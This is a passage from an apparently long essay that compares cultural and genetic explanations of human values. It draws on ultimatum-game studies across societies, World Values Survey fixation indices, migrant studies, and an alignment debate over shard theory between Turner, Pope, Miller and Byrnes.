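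The table leaves out refusals in Lamalera because the anthropologist there showed responders made-up offers. Elsewhere, responders refused between none and 40% of offers, and the rate did not depend simply on how low the offers were. Tsimane responders refused none of the offers of 30% or less, which made up nearly half the total. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Neither greed nor a liking for equal shares would make someone turn down 60%, so these refusals probably reflect local ideas about what a person owes after accepting a gift.

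Contributions in public goods games also varied. The Machiguenga contributed 22% on average, compared with 43% for University of Michigan students who played with the same experimenters and procedure. Societies with similar averages can also differ in how much their members vary. The Tsimane contributed 54%, close to the usual student average, but only 5% of them gave nothing and 1.5% gave everything, compared with 33% and 26% of the Michigan students.

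Henrich and colleagues tried to explain these results with each person's sex, age, education and wealth, and found no consistent pattern within or between groups. How a society made its living explained more. Average offers were higher where people traded more in markets, and where they gained more from cooperating in their everyday work.

### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, reports a second round of experiments with 2,148 people. The team replaced ten of the fifteen populations and added a game in which one player divides a sum with another while a third watches. The third player receives an amount equal to half the sum and can give up a fifth of that money to punish the divider, who then loses three times the amount given up. If the sum is $100 and the divider keeps $90, a third player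 who pays $10 reduces the divider's takings to $60.

The team theorized that dealing fairly with strangers is largely a product of history. For most of the human past, exchange beyond the local group was dangerous. Markets work better when people who will never meet again expect fair treatment from each other, so societies that came to depend on markets should have developed stronger norms of fairness toward strangers. The researchers measured this dependence as the percentage of calories that a household bought. The average ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and in a community in Missouri.

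Average offers across populations ranged from 26 to 47% in the dictator game, 25 to 51% in the ultimatum game, and 20 to 43% in the punishment game. In the dictator game, each extra percentage point of calories that people bought was associated with an offer 0.17 points higher, and following Christianity or Islam was associated with an offer 6.4 points higher. People who buy all their food and follow a world religion are therefore predicted to offer about 23 points more (0.17 × 100 + 6.4) than people who buy no food and follow a local religion, which is slightly more than the gap between the most and least generous populations. The corresponding predicted differences were 20 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the punishment game.

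The figure for religion is much less reliable than the one for markets. Few participants followed a local religion or no religion, and they were unevenly spread across the world. When the researchers controlled for continent, the effect of religion on offers disappeared but the effect of markets remained.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish. The statistical model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 people and half in one of 5,000. A possible reason is that small communities can control cheats through reputation, which works less well when people don't all know one another.

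### Swedish heritability and the gap between societies

The average Swedish twin would refuse any offer below about a third of the money. More than half the offers to Quichua responders were 30% or less, and the responders accepted all of these. Stakes and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but a typical Swede would have refused most of the offers the Quichua received.

The 42% heritability estimate from the Swedish study concerns differences among Swedes, such as why one holds out for half and another will settle for a tenth. It does not explain the gap between Swedes and Quichua, because the calculation removes the Swedish average, just as it removed the strict society's extra 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warned readers about this. Natural Rationality's blog post about the study, *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), quotes their reminder that heritability measures "the genetically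 determined variation around some average behavior". They added that the estimate is not direct evidence of how evolution produced the behaviour.

Nobody among the Tsimane refused an offer, so the heritability of refusing would be undefined there. Responders might still differ in the lowest offer they would accept, and a study of these thresholds could detect that. But a custom of taking what one is given can reduce those differences too, since no threshold can fall below zero. Thresholds of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a mean of 30 and a variance of 200. If a custom lowers each by 20 points, but not below zero, they become 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 136.

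The twin samples also hardly vary in the characteristic that best predicts a society's average offer, since almost everyone in Sweden buys almost all their food. Any effect of living in a market society on people's ideas of fairness therefore applies to nearly all the twins and becomes part of the population mean.

Researchers who compare individuals from many places often give each community its own baseline, called a fixed effect, which absorbs whatever its members have in common. The analysts of the second round avoided this problem by leaving these baselines out. Henrich explains that they did so because norms belong to groups, so much of the relevant variation lies between communities. The population mean in the twin model is a baseline of this kind.

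Even in a worldwide sample, the share of variance that lies between societies would be a poor measure of how much they differ. In the second round, all the measured characteristics together accounted for only about 10% of the variation between individual dictator offers. But the share of calories people bought accounted alone for 52% of the variation between the populations' averages, because averaging over about 30 people cancels most of the individual variation. If the standard deviation were 20 points among individuals within a society and 6 points among the societies' averages (plausible for averages that span 21 points), differences between societies would make up 36/(36 + 400), or 8%, of the pooled variance. The most and least generous societies would still be 21 points apart, about one standard deviation of offers within a society.

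Heritability also doesn't limit how far a society could change, as the heights of North and South Koreans illustrate. Cesarini quotes the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who took evidence of heritability to mean that a British royal commission on the distribution of income and wealth "might as well pack up". Cesarini also quotes a sarcastic reply that if eyesight turned out to be largely genetic, a royal commission on the distribution of eyeglasses might as well pack up too. Glasses help people whose bad eyesight is entirely genetic, and a fairness norm could likewise raise the offers of people who differ genetically in generosity.

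The societies also have some generosity in common. People did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the 15 societies, and the average offer in each was at least a quarter of the money. In the groups where somebody refused an offer, proposers offered more on average than the amount that would have earned them the most money. Comparing the societies can't show whether this shared minimum evolved or every society teaches it, but it seems to depend partly on the ability to imagine how the responder will react, which nearly everyone has. About a third of autistic people offer nothing in the ultimatum game, presumably because they find this hard.

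### Doubts about the evidence

Behaviour in a single anonymous game with an experimenter's money is a stable habit, though it may be a weak guide to everyday conduct because the situation is odd. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, tested more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others and reported more trust in strangers. Cooperation was about equally stable over time in the American and Norwegian samples. Raising the stakes of the ultimatum game to as much as three months' income hardly changes the results.

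These experiments don't test how people treat each other outside the laboratory. Cash and anonymity probably prompt people to follow their local rules for dealing with strangers, so the Machiguenga's low offers don't show that they are ungenerous to their relatives and neighbours. The twin studies have the same weakness. If the amount a Swede gives in a dictator game is a poor guide to their everyday generosity, the heritability of that amount is a poor guide to the heritability of everyday generosity.

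More seriously, the societies differ in much besides culture. The Hadza and the people of Missouri differ in wealth, schooling, diet, climate and ancestry as well as in what they teach their children. In the second round, the effect of markets remained after controlling for income, wealth, education, age, sex, household size and community size. But buying food is itself partly an economic circumstance, and fair dealing may help markets grow, while markets may also encourage fair dealing. There were also only 15 populations, and the Au fit the pattern badly because they buy about 1% of their calories but make fairly high offers. Excluding them raises the share of variation that markets explain from 52% to 71%.

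Comparing groups within one region removes some of the other differences between them. Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average, and Hadza in small camps offered 27%. Genetic differences are unlikely to explain a gap between camps of the same people, though generous people may prefer large camps. In Ecuador, the anthropologist John Patton paired Quichua and Achuar players at random, so proposers from both peoples faced the same mix of responders. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. Both peoples garden in tropical forest, and the researchers ranked them almost equally low on market trade and on the benefits of cooperation. Local norms are therefore a plausible explanation, although some of the gap could be chance because there were only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers.

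Some findings from these games have failed to replicate, particularly those about individual genes. In *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms*, Cesarini, Apicella and colleagues (2010) tested nine variants of the oxytocin receptor gene, which earlier research had linked to generosity in the dictator game. They found no significant association with behaviour in either of the two games they used. Like the unsuccessful search for variants linked to ideology, this result doesn't contradict the twin estimates.

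The differences between societies have replicated better. The second round used a different procedure and ten new populations, and average offers again rose with dependence on markets. It also reproduced the earlier ultimatum results in four of the places the researchers revisited, including among the Au, whose high offers had looked anomalous. The researchers added a second people from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern.

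## Comparing values between countries and after migration

A norm that everyone in a country learns is hidden in the population mean. To see its effect, researchers have to compare populations with different norms, as Henrich's team did when they ran the ultimatum game in small-scale societies. Surveys allow the same comparison for values in general and cover many more people. The most widely used is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked national samples about family, work, religion, politics and trust since 1981.

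### The fixation index

Much of this research uses a statistic from population genetics called the fixation index, or F_ST, which is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Nautilus' *The cultural distances between us* illustrates it with eye colour. F_ST is 1 if everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown eyes, because all the variation lies between the populations, and 0 if both have the same mix of colours. To apply the index to culture, researchers treat each survey question as a position in the genome and each possible answer as a gene variant.

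Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, give the formula as

F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the probability that two random people from the whole population give different answers to a question, and H_g is the same probability for two random people from the same group. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 30% of people in one and 70% in the other answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Two people from the same country give different answers with probability 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42, so H_g is 0.42. In the pooled population, half answer yes, so H_T is 0.5. F_ST is therefore (0.5 − 0.42)/0.5 = 0.16.

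When two groups are the same size and their pooled answers split evenly, F_ST is the square of the gap between their percentages.

| Yes in country 1 | Yes in country 2 | F_ST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.01 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.04 |
| 36% | 64% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 |

F_ST squares the differences between countries, which makes them look small. With an F_ST of 0.08, nearly two thirds of one country can hold a view that nearly two thirds of the other reject.

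The index also shrinks when people within each group disagree among themselves. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) gives an example with two equal groups and four possible answers. If 90% of one group choose the second answer and 10% choose the first, and the other group does the reverse, F_ST is 0.64. If one group splits evenly between the first two answers and the other splits evenly between the last two, F_ST is only 0.33, even though the groups have no answer in common. This matters less in real survey data, because a related index without this drawback ranks countries almost identically.

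### How far apart countries are

Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated F_ST between pairs of countries from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. The table shows some of the distances from the United States and from China.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Australia | 0.035 | 0.131 |
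| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Every distance from either country is below 0.3. The lenient and strict societies in the wallet example, which are 2 standard deviations apart, would have an F_ST of 0.5. That is more than twice the distance between the United States and Egypt, so the example exaggerates how much countries differ on the average survey question, though not necessarily on every question.

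Two countries at the same distance from a third may be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both about 0.11 from the United States, but 0.261 from each other.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within large populations. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. On average, regions of India differ from one another more than the United States differs from Germany. This matters for the twin evidence because most of it comes from the United States, which is unusually uniform internally, and from Britain and Australia, which are close to the United States on this measure.

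The distances are correlated with differences in behavior as well as in opinions. Other researchers had left wallets for people to find in 33 countries, and people returned fewer of them in countries whose survey answers were further from those of the United States. The correlation was −0.53 for wallets without money and −0.49 for wallets with money. People in more distant countries also donated less blood. But these countries tend to be poorer and have weaker institutions, so the correlations can't be attributed to learned norms alone.

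### Cultural and genetic distance

Countries could also differ in their answers because their people differ genetically. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries to learn whether competition between large groups could have shaped human cooperation, which is possible only if the groups differ. According to Desmet and colleagues, the paper used 150 pairs of neighbours and found an average cultural F_ST of 0.08, about ten times the genetic figure. Bell and colleagues thought even this was probably too low, as quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

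Migration helps explain why neighbouring groups can be genetically similar but have different customs. People who marry into a neighbouring group bring their genes with them, and a little intermarriage in each generation is enough to make the groups nearly identical genetically. But newcomers may adopt the customs of the group they join, so the groups' customs can stay different for centuries.

Genetic and cultural distance can differ widely. Hong Kong's genetic distance from Britain is about forty times its distance from China (F_ST of 0.04 against 0.001), but Muthukrishna and colleagues describe Hong Kong as culturally similar to both, because Britain governed it for over a century.

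None of this rules out a genetic contribution to differences in values. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* reports that countries that are further apart genetically also tend to differ more in their values, even after controlling for language and geography. The most natural explanation is that populations that have lived apart longer have had more time to diverge both genetically and in their customs. The correlation alone can't confirm this, because country surveys don't hold ancestry constant. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their own data depend on genes and personal experience as well as on culture.

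### Most of the variance lies within countries

Desmet and colleagues calculated that 7.4% of the variance in answers to the World Values Survey lies between countries. Differences between ethnic groups account for only 1.2% of the variance within a country. In an average country, two randomly chosen people give different answers to a randomly chosen question 53% of the time. The figure ranges from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia.

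Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. They used three datasets, including a representative sample of 84,887 people in 62 countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Falk and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with the Global Preferences Survey, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, reciprocity and trust in about 80,000 people in 76 countries. These preferences varied substantially between countries, but they varied more within them.

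The low F_ST for values is a serious objection to the view that culture contributes a lot to them. If every nation had its own values and taught them effectively, its citizens would mostly agree with one another and disagree with foreigners, and F_ST would be close to 1, as it is for native language. The actual figure is 0.074, so someone's country is a poor guide to their opinions.

The 7.4% figure also weakens the possible objection that twin studies find high heritability only because they sample few countries. Suppose twin studies in every country found a heritability of 40% and a shared environment of 10%, and 7.4% of the worldwide variance lay between countries. A twin study of the whole world would then find a heritability of 0.4 × 0.926, or 37%, and a shared environment of about 17%. For the values in these surveys, adding the rest of the world would barely change the heritability,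 whereas combining the lenient and strict societies halved it.

The 92.6% of the variation that lies within countries includes differences between a country's subcultures, so it doesn't measure what people owe to their genes and personal history. It also includes noise from careless answers and misunderstood questions. If half of it were noise, removing the noise would raise the share between countries from 7.4% to 14%. But some of the 7.4% must come from differences in wealth, age and ancestry rather than culture.

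### Abstract values and particular customs

Survey designers need questions that make sense in every country. Desmet and colleagues left out 74 questions that could apply to only one country, and for their main figures they used only questions that had been asked in at least 50 countries. This makes the comparison fair, but it favours broad matters, such as whether family is important, over the rules about who counts as family and what people owe them. Two societies can, for example, value generosity equally but disagree about whether it extends to strangers.

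Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked 759 people from four neighbouring herding peoples in northern Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) about 49 specific norms on matters such as raiding, punishment, cooperation and family life. Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the peoples and was at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of one people. By comparison, the largest genetic F_ST in a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

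Handley and Mathew also asked people what someone should do in 16 situations where they could help or harm another person. The more two peoples differed in their norms, the less willing their members were to help each other. The predicted probability that someone would endorse the cooperative act nearly halved as F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15. People were most willing to help when the other person was hungry or injured, and least willing to trust a stranger to sell their cow and bring back the money.

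Neighbouring peoples thus differ about as much in these norms as the United States and China do in the World Values Survey. Still, about four fifths or more of the variance lay within each people. Asking about particular customs raises culture's measured share of the variance, but that share stays below half, at least for norms like these.

The choice of questions strongly affects any such average. If nine questions have an F_ST of 0.07 and a tenth asks about native language, with an F_ST near 1, the average is about 0.16. Nobody has a list of all human values to sample fairly, so there is no single correct figure.

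### How people fill in questionnaires

People may rate themselves against their neighbours. Someone in the strict society who is a little careless about lost property might call himself "not very honest", although he would return more wallets than most people in the lenient one. If everybody did this, the two societies would have the same average score, and the 20-point gap would be missing from the data researchers use to calculate variances.

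This effect would be a serious problem for value surveys, but Fischer and Schwartz report that they ruled out both it and differences in how people use rating scales as explanations for their results. The effect is therefore a weak objection to their finding, but it is still a reason to prefer evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves, such as whether they return lost wallets.

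A different step shrinks the distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues report. People in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, so the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", and did the same for similar answers. Suppose that in one country 70% call religion very important, 20% rather important and 10% unimportant, while in another the first two figures are reversed. Merging the answers lowers F_ST from 0.21 to zero. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that this hides real differences of degree, but accept it because they couldn't distinguish those differences from habits of answering.

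### Culture outside people's heads

*Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* accepts that values vary much more within countries than between them, and so proposes a different idea of culture. On this view, a society's culture is external to individuals and consists of the values that underlie and justify its institutions. A person who cares little about competition, for example, may still go to a school that grades on a curve and work for a firm that pays by results.

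Locating culture in institutions explains how societies can run on different principles while their members hold similar ranges of opinion, but it doesn't show that people's own values are learned. The debate about human values concerns the culture that people have learned from others and now hold themselves.

### What a small share of variance can mean

A share of variance has no natural threshold above which it counts as large. According to *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes*, the arithmetic of variance does not determine whether a cultural F_ST of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 is large or small.

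Country's 7.4% share is large compared with the shares of other influences. In the data that Desmet and colleagues used, a person's age, sex, education and household income together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average answer, and adding ethnic group raised this to 4.1%. Almost nothing predicts individual survey answers well, partly because they are noisy.

Small shares of variance can also matter a great deal in politics. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war was more likely in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their values, although these differences were a tiny part of the total variance in every country. The direction of the effect is uncertain, because war may drive groups' values apart. But people clearly notice average differences that look negligible as a share of variance.

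Like heritability, the between-country share of variance measures only differences. The finding that most variance lies within countries therefore counts against the idea that each nation has its own distinctive values, but it is much weaker evidence about how far people everywhere depend on learning for their values.

### Attitudes that change over time

A population's genes hardly change in a generation, so changes in its values over that time must have other causes. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* reports an analysis of 40 years of World Values Survey data from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. Values became more different worldwide but more similar within regions. Decades ago, Australians and Pakistanis disapproved of divorce and disobedient children to a similar extent, but their views have since diverged.

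Economic growth, contraception and schooling changed over the same decades, and immigration changed who lives in Australia. The trend is stronger evidence against a genetic explanation than for a cultural one.

### People who move

Migration separates influences that usually occur together, because migrants leave behind their home country's schools, laws and public opinion but keep their genes and much of their upbringing.

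Fisman and Miguel (2007), whose data Muthukrishna and colleagues use, studied unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York. The diplomats all parked in the same city, and diplomatic immunity protected all of them from punishment for not paying. Yet the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat ranged from 0 for some countries to 249 for others, and diplomats from more corrupt countries had more. Because these conditions were the same for everyone, the diplomats must have brought the difference with them. They may have brought habits they learned at home, but corrupt governments may also choose different kinds of people as diplomats.

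Economists have used a similar method to study ordinary migration, usually by looking at the children of immigrants, who did not decide to move. Desmet and colleagues cite several of these studies. Fernández and Fogli (2009) looked at women in the 1970 American census who were born in the United States to parents born elsewhere. They measured the parents' culture by how many women had worked, and how many children women had, in the country of ancestry in earlier decades. Women worked more if more women had worked in their ancestral country, and had more children if its birth rate had been higher. Differences in education and in their husbands' characteristics did not account for this. Alesina and Giuliano made a similar comparison for the strength of family ties.

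Luttmer and Singhal (2011) studied the opinions of immigrants in Europe about redistributing income. Immigrants favoured more redistribution if people in their country of birth did, and the average opinion there had about as large an effect as the immigrant's own household income. The effect of the birth country persisted among immigrants' children.

All these studies compare people of different ancestry in roughly the same surroundings. They show that families pass something down after the move, but parents pass on genes as well as customs, so the comparison can't separate the two. It also doesn't measure the new country's influence, which affects everyone in the sample.

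Cameron and colleagues (2015) had people of Chinese ethnicity in Australia play games that measure altruism, trust and attitudes to risk and competition. Those who had received more of their education in the West behaved more like Westerners. The participants had much the same ancestry, so genetic differences between Chinese and Western populations can't explain the pattern. However, people who seek out a Western education may already be more Western in outlook.

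### What each comparison holds constant

Suppose that, in the wallet example, the strict society's 20-point lead consists of 12 points from schools and public life, 6 from what parents teach and 2 from genetic differences, and that these effects simply add up. The table shows what researchers using these designs would find in people who grew up in one place or the other.

| Group | Average score |
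| --- | --- |
| Natives of the lenient society | 50 |
| Babies from the strict society, adopted into lenient families | 52 |
| Children of strict immigrants, raised in the lenient society | 58 |
| People in the strict society | 70 |

Immigrants' children differ from natives by 8 points, which is the combined effect of their parents' teaching and genes. They differ from people in the strict society by 12 points, which is the effect of schools and public life.

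Both results depend on emigrants being typical of the country they leave. People often move because they dislike the rules at home, and governments often admit only those with certain skills. If emigrants from the strict society were 5 points more lenient than the average there, and passed half of that difference on to their children, the children would score 55.5 instead of 58. Researchers would then put the effect of schools and public life at 14.5 points instead of 12, and would underestimate what parents pass on. Emigrants who were unusually attached to their home country's customs would cause the opposite error. Studying immigrants' children, who didn't choose to move, only partly solves this problem because their genes and upbringing come from people who did.

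Studies of children adopted abroad in infancy come closest to separating the effects of a country's culture from those of its people's genes. Unlike adoption within one country, adoption abroad changes the child's language, schools and laws as well as the household. In the table, the adopted children differ from the natives by only the 2 points due to genes, and the other 18 points of the gap are due to upbringing, both in the household and in the wider society.

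Real adoptions abroad do not cleanly isolate the effect of culture. Some children spend their first months or years in an orphanage, which may affect them for reasons unrelated to culture. Parents who adopt from abroad are often richer and better educated than their neighbours. Where the children look different from the people around them, others may treat them as foreigners, which may lead them to take an interest in the customs of their birth country. Researchers would need separate comparisons to address these problems, for example with children whom similar families adopted within their own country.

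Researchers can also compare people who have not migrated but live on either side of a cultural border. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* reports that people on either side of the border between German and French speakers in Switzerland are nearly identical genetically, but differ culturally in decisions that affect how many children they have and how they protect their health. Because the two groups also have much the same national institutions, this is one of the better demonstrations that culture alone can keep neighbours different. However, the study covers only a few kinds of decision and two groups whose cultures have much in common.

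### Content that every society teaches

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, proposed that his ten types of value might be recognisable everywhere, and tested this with 97 samples from 44 countries. Fischer and Schwartz later found that people in all the countries they studied largely agree in attaching high importance to values of autonomy, relatedness and competence.

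As with the minimum of generosity in the ultimatum game, this agreement could have evolved or been taught everywhere. Every society might have to teach the same things, because a group whose members do not care for their children or keep any promises would not last. Studying migrants cannot show which happened either. Adults in both Cairo and Toronto teach that promises matter, so a child who moves from one to the other keeps much the same attitude to promises, whether or not that attitude depends on teaching.

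Vitamin C is a useful parallel, which Uchiyama and colleagues discuss for another purpose. Most animals make their own, but humans have lost the working gene and depend on food for it. Among people who all eat enough fruit, differences in vitamin C intake would account for none of the differences in health. Its importance became obvious when sailors on long voyages ran out of fresh food and developed scurvy. No group of people has gone without the lessons that every society teaches, so the importance of those lessons has not been revealed in the same way.

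## Heritability and the size of the human value generator

A lesson that every society teaches adds nothing to the variance in people's values, but anyone building a mind with typical human values would still have to supply it. Researchers in AI alignment disagree about how much the builder would have to supply. The value generator is everything that goes into producing a typical adult's values: the genes, the way the brain learns, and what it learns from. Its size is its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller used heritability estimates to argue against one theory of the generator, and the exchange that followed is the clearest case of people using variance to measure description length.

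### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner's 2022 essay starts from a problem facing designers who want an AI system to care about trees. A large neural network will probably learn some concept of a tree during training, but nobody can say beforehand where in the network the concept will form or how the network will encode it. So the designers can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the system thinks there are.

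Turner thinks the genome has the same problem with people. He assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex, the part of the brain that probably holds most learned knowledge, is random at first. If so, the concept of death forms in different neurons in different people. Genes then can't build a circuit that fires exactly when a person thinks about death, so they can't attach fear directly to that thought. For the same reason, he thinks they can't build detectors for thoughts about cheating on a partner, or for the belief that somebody else has higher status.

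Genes can build circuits that respond to raw sensation, because the genome fixes where the signals from the eyes and skin arrive. Turner accepts, for example, that people could have an innate detector for cute faces that works directly on signals from the retina. He concludes that the innate machinery must be fairly simple, consisting of learning rules, settings for different brain regions, and rewards tied to things the body can sense.

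If a concept formed in roughly the same place in everybody's brain, genes could build a circuit that connected to that place. But Turner points to the brains of people who are blind from birth, which divide up their functions very differently. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was meant to produce. He concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of people caring about one another.

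Turner first put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 4%, then at 8%, and then at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, because a training method called gradient routing seemed able to steer what a network learns into chosen regions, and genes might do something similar. He therefore gives the argument less weight now than he did when Miller attacked it.

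### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory, which they set out in September 2022. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it in an interview with Pope as a perspective on alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

A shard is a learned habit of choice that particular situations trigger. For example, when a toddler grabs a slice of melon and tastes sugar, the reward strengthens whatever in the brain led to the grab. After enough repetitions, the sight of melon makes the child reach for it. Years later, the child can plan, and asks for melon at the shop. If smiling faces are also rewarding, and the adults in a family smile when children admit they did something wrong, a habit of honesty could grow in the same way. On this account, an adult's values are a large collection of such habits. Turner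 and Pope contrast this with the view that human values are "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives".

If they are right, most of the detail in a person's values comes from experience, and much of that experience is cultural.

### "The same household and culture"

Miller called shard theory a relatively "blank slate" theory and replied with evidence from behaviour genetics. In the 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies of 17,804 traits, the average heritability was 0.49. He listed heritable political, religious and moral attitudes, and brain-scan studies in which genes influenced connections throughout the cortex, not only in the deeper regions that handle reward. In a meta-analysis of 476 estimates for animal behaviour, the average heritability was 0.24.

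He added that shared family environment explains relatively little of the variation in many values. He described shared environment as including everything that children have in common when they grow up "in the same household and culture", but including culture is a mistake.

C covers only what makes one family's children differ from another's, so a culture that all the families in a sample share adds nothing to it. Miller's sentence would have been right if he had written only "in the same household", because the evidence shows that differences between homes in one country have little effect on most attitudes. By adding "and culture", he made a small C look like evidence that culture hardly matters either.

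Miller's essay also includes "local culture" among the things C covers. This is easier to defend, because subcultures that children are born into do add to C.

Miller also explains that behaviour geneticists have always tried to account for variation in traits, not for how a trait develops in a person. Shard theory is about how values develop, so Miller goes beyond the limit he correctly described when he applies his evidence to the theory.

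### What the shard theorists expected

The commenter tailcalled pointed out the error: "Culture affects the mean values, not the individual differences in values within a culture". This is true of anything a whole country shares, but not of its subcultures.

tailcalled also argued that heritability carries over from causes to effects. If genes affect which surroundings people end up in, and the surroundings shape their values, then the values will be heritable. So even a theory in which experience does nearly all the work implies heritable values.

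Pope was surprised that Miller had read shard theory as a blank-slate view. His rough guess was that genes explain about 50% of the variance in any given trait, including values, which is almost exactly the average Miller cited. Since both sides expected this figure, it can't count against either of them. Pope said that shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't imply any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He also expected reward circuits to differ from person to person. He doubted that breeders could have domesticated foxes unless the foxes' reward circuits varied.

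Byrnes described how such differences could affect an abstract attitude. In his example, Alice's innate reward function (the part of the brain that determines what feels good or bad) makes her receptive to authoritarian ideas. If she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she will have met many people and read widely, and the authoritarian arguments she encountered will have appealed to her more than to other people. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward function would do this.

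Byrnes's account also addresses a finding Miller thought especially damaging. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and some other traits show smaller rises. Miller reasoned that if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall with age. On Byrnes's account it should rise, because people need time to find the ways of life that suit their reward function. Pope compared this to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. An untrained system acts at random whatever its reward function is, and the reward shapes its behavior only as training goes on.

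Byrnes answered the evidence from brain scans by distinguishing large-scale wiring from local wiring. He agrees that genes determine which regions connect to which, and thinks that only the local connections begin at random. Similarly, engineers who build image-recognition networks fix the layout of the layers but start with random connection strengths, so all of the network's knowledge of images still comes from training. If people differ genetically in the large-scale layout, scans will show heritable differences throughout the cortex, even though every concept stored there is learned.

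Mathematical ability is a good example of the difference between a heritable trait and one that genes encode. Turner thinks it is heritable but genes probably don't encode it, since our ancestors gained nothing from algebra. The genetic differences may instead lie in how well certain brain regions learn, whatever they are learning.

Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 copies of a language model on the same text and varies only the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network. Any consistent difference between the copies comes from the learning rate, so the "heritability" of those differences is 100%. Yet all the information the copies contain about history or cooking comes from the text, which explains none of the differences because it was the same for every copy.

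### Miller's best case

Miller also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on heritability. He argues that selection keeps whichever gene variants build animals that avoid dying, by whatever route, so evolution never has to find the concept of death in anybody's brain. Jumping spiders, for example, have an extra pair of eyes that detect predators coming from behind. Nobody fully understands how genes build a hand or an immune system either, but they do. Miller therefore thinks the claim that genes can't instil a fear of death rests on a failure of imagination.

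Turner agreed that evolution has made people likely to be afraid when death seems near, and was asking only what kind of circuit produces the fear. He also warned that biologists notice the adaptations that evolved and miss the ones that didn't. In his hypothetical example, frogs learn from experience that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but their senses can't detect it directly, so evolution might have no way to make them avoid it from birth. An observer who saw how well the frogs handled everything else would never notice that they lacked this inborn avoidance.

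Miller also argues, following Cosmides and Tooby, that the genome can leave out any information that the environment reliably provides. Genes don't need to encode how objects fall, since every child will see objects fall. Lungs don't grow properly without oxygen and nitrogen at the right pressures, but it would be odd to say that lungs learn their structure from the air. Miller thinks much of what people call learning is like this, and that using the word makes them less likely to ask what a mechanism evolved to do.

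Miller also points to heritable traits that appear late. People show heritable differences in sexual jealousy only after puberty, and in parenting only once they have children. This is a fair objection to the idea that genes act only before birth, but his opponents in the exchange didn't hold that idea. Byrnes said the innate reward function changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty, and Pope said rewards keep shaping values throughout life.

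Miller's most relevant claim about the size of the generator is that most mammals share most of the fundamental values people would want an AI system to have. Other mammals have little culture, so if he is right, evolution supplies the most important part of human values, and culture adds variations. Biologists could test this by comparing species. Twin studies can't test it, because people would hardly differ in whether they have these values.

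The argument about reliable environments is harder to apply to values than to gravity. Children everywhere grow up among adults who talk to them, feed them and object when they hit people. If the genome relies on those adults to provide certain lessons, those lessons are part of what culture supplies. A designer who wanted to reproduce human values in an AI system would need both the genome's contribution and the adults'. Miller separates regularities that recur in every generation from novel cultural traditions, but a lesson that every society has always taught belongs in both.

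### A million bits

You can learn little about the size of the generator from a heritability estimate. For example, suppose a person's values could be written as a string of a million bits. Everyone in the population has the same 999,900 bits, and people differ only in the other 100. Children inherit each of those 100 bits genetically, from one parent or the other at random, and nothing else affects those bits.

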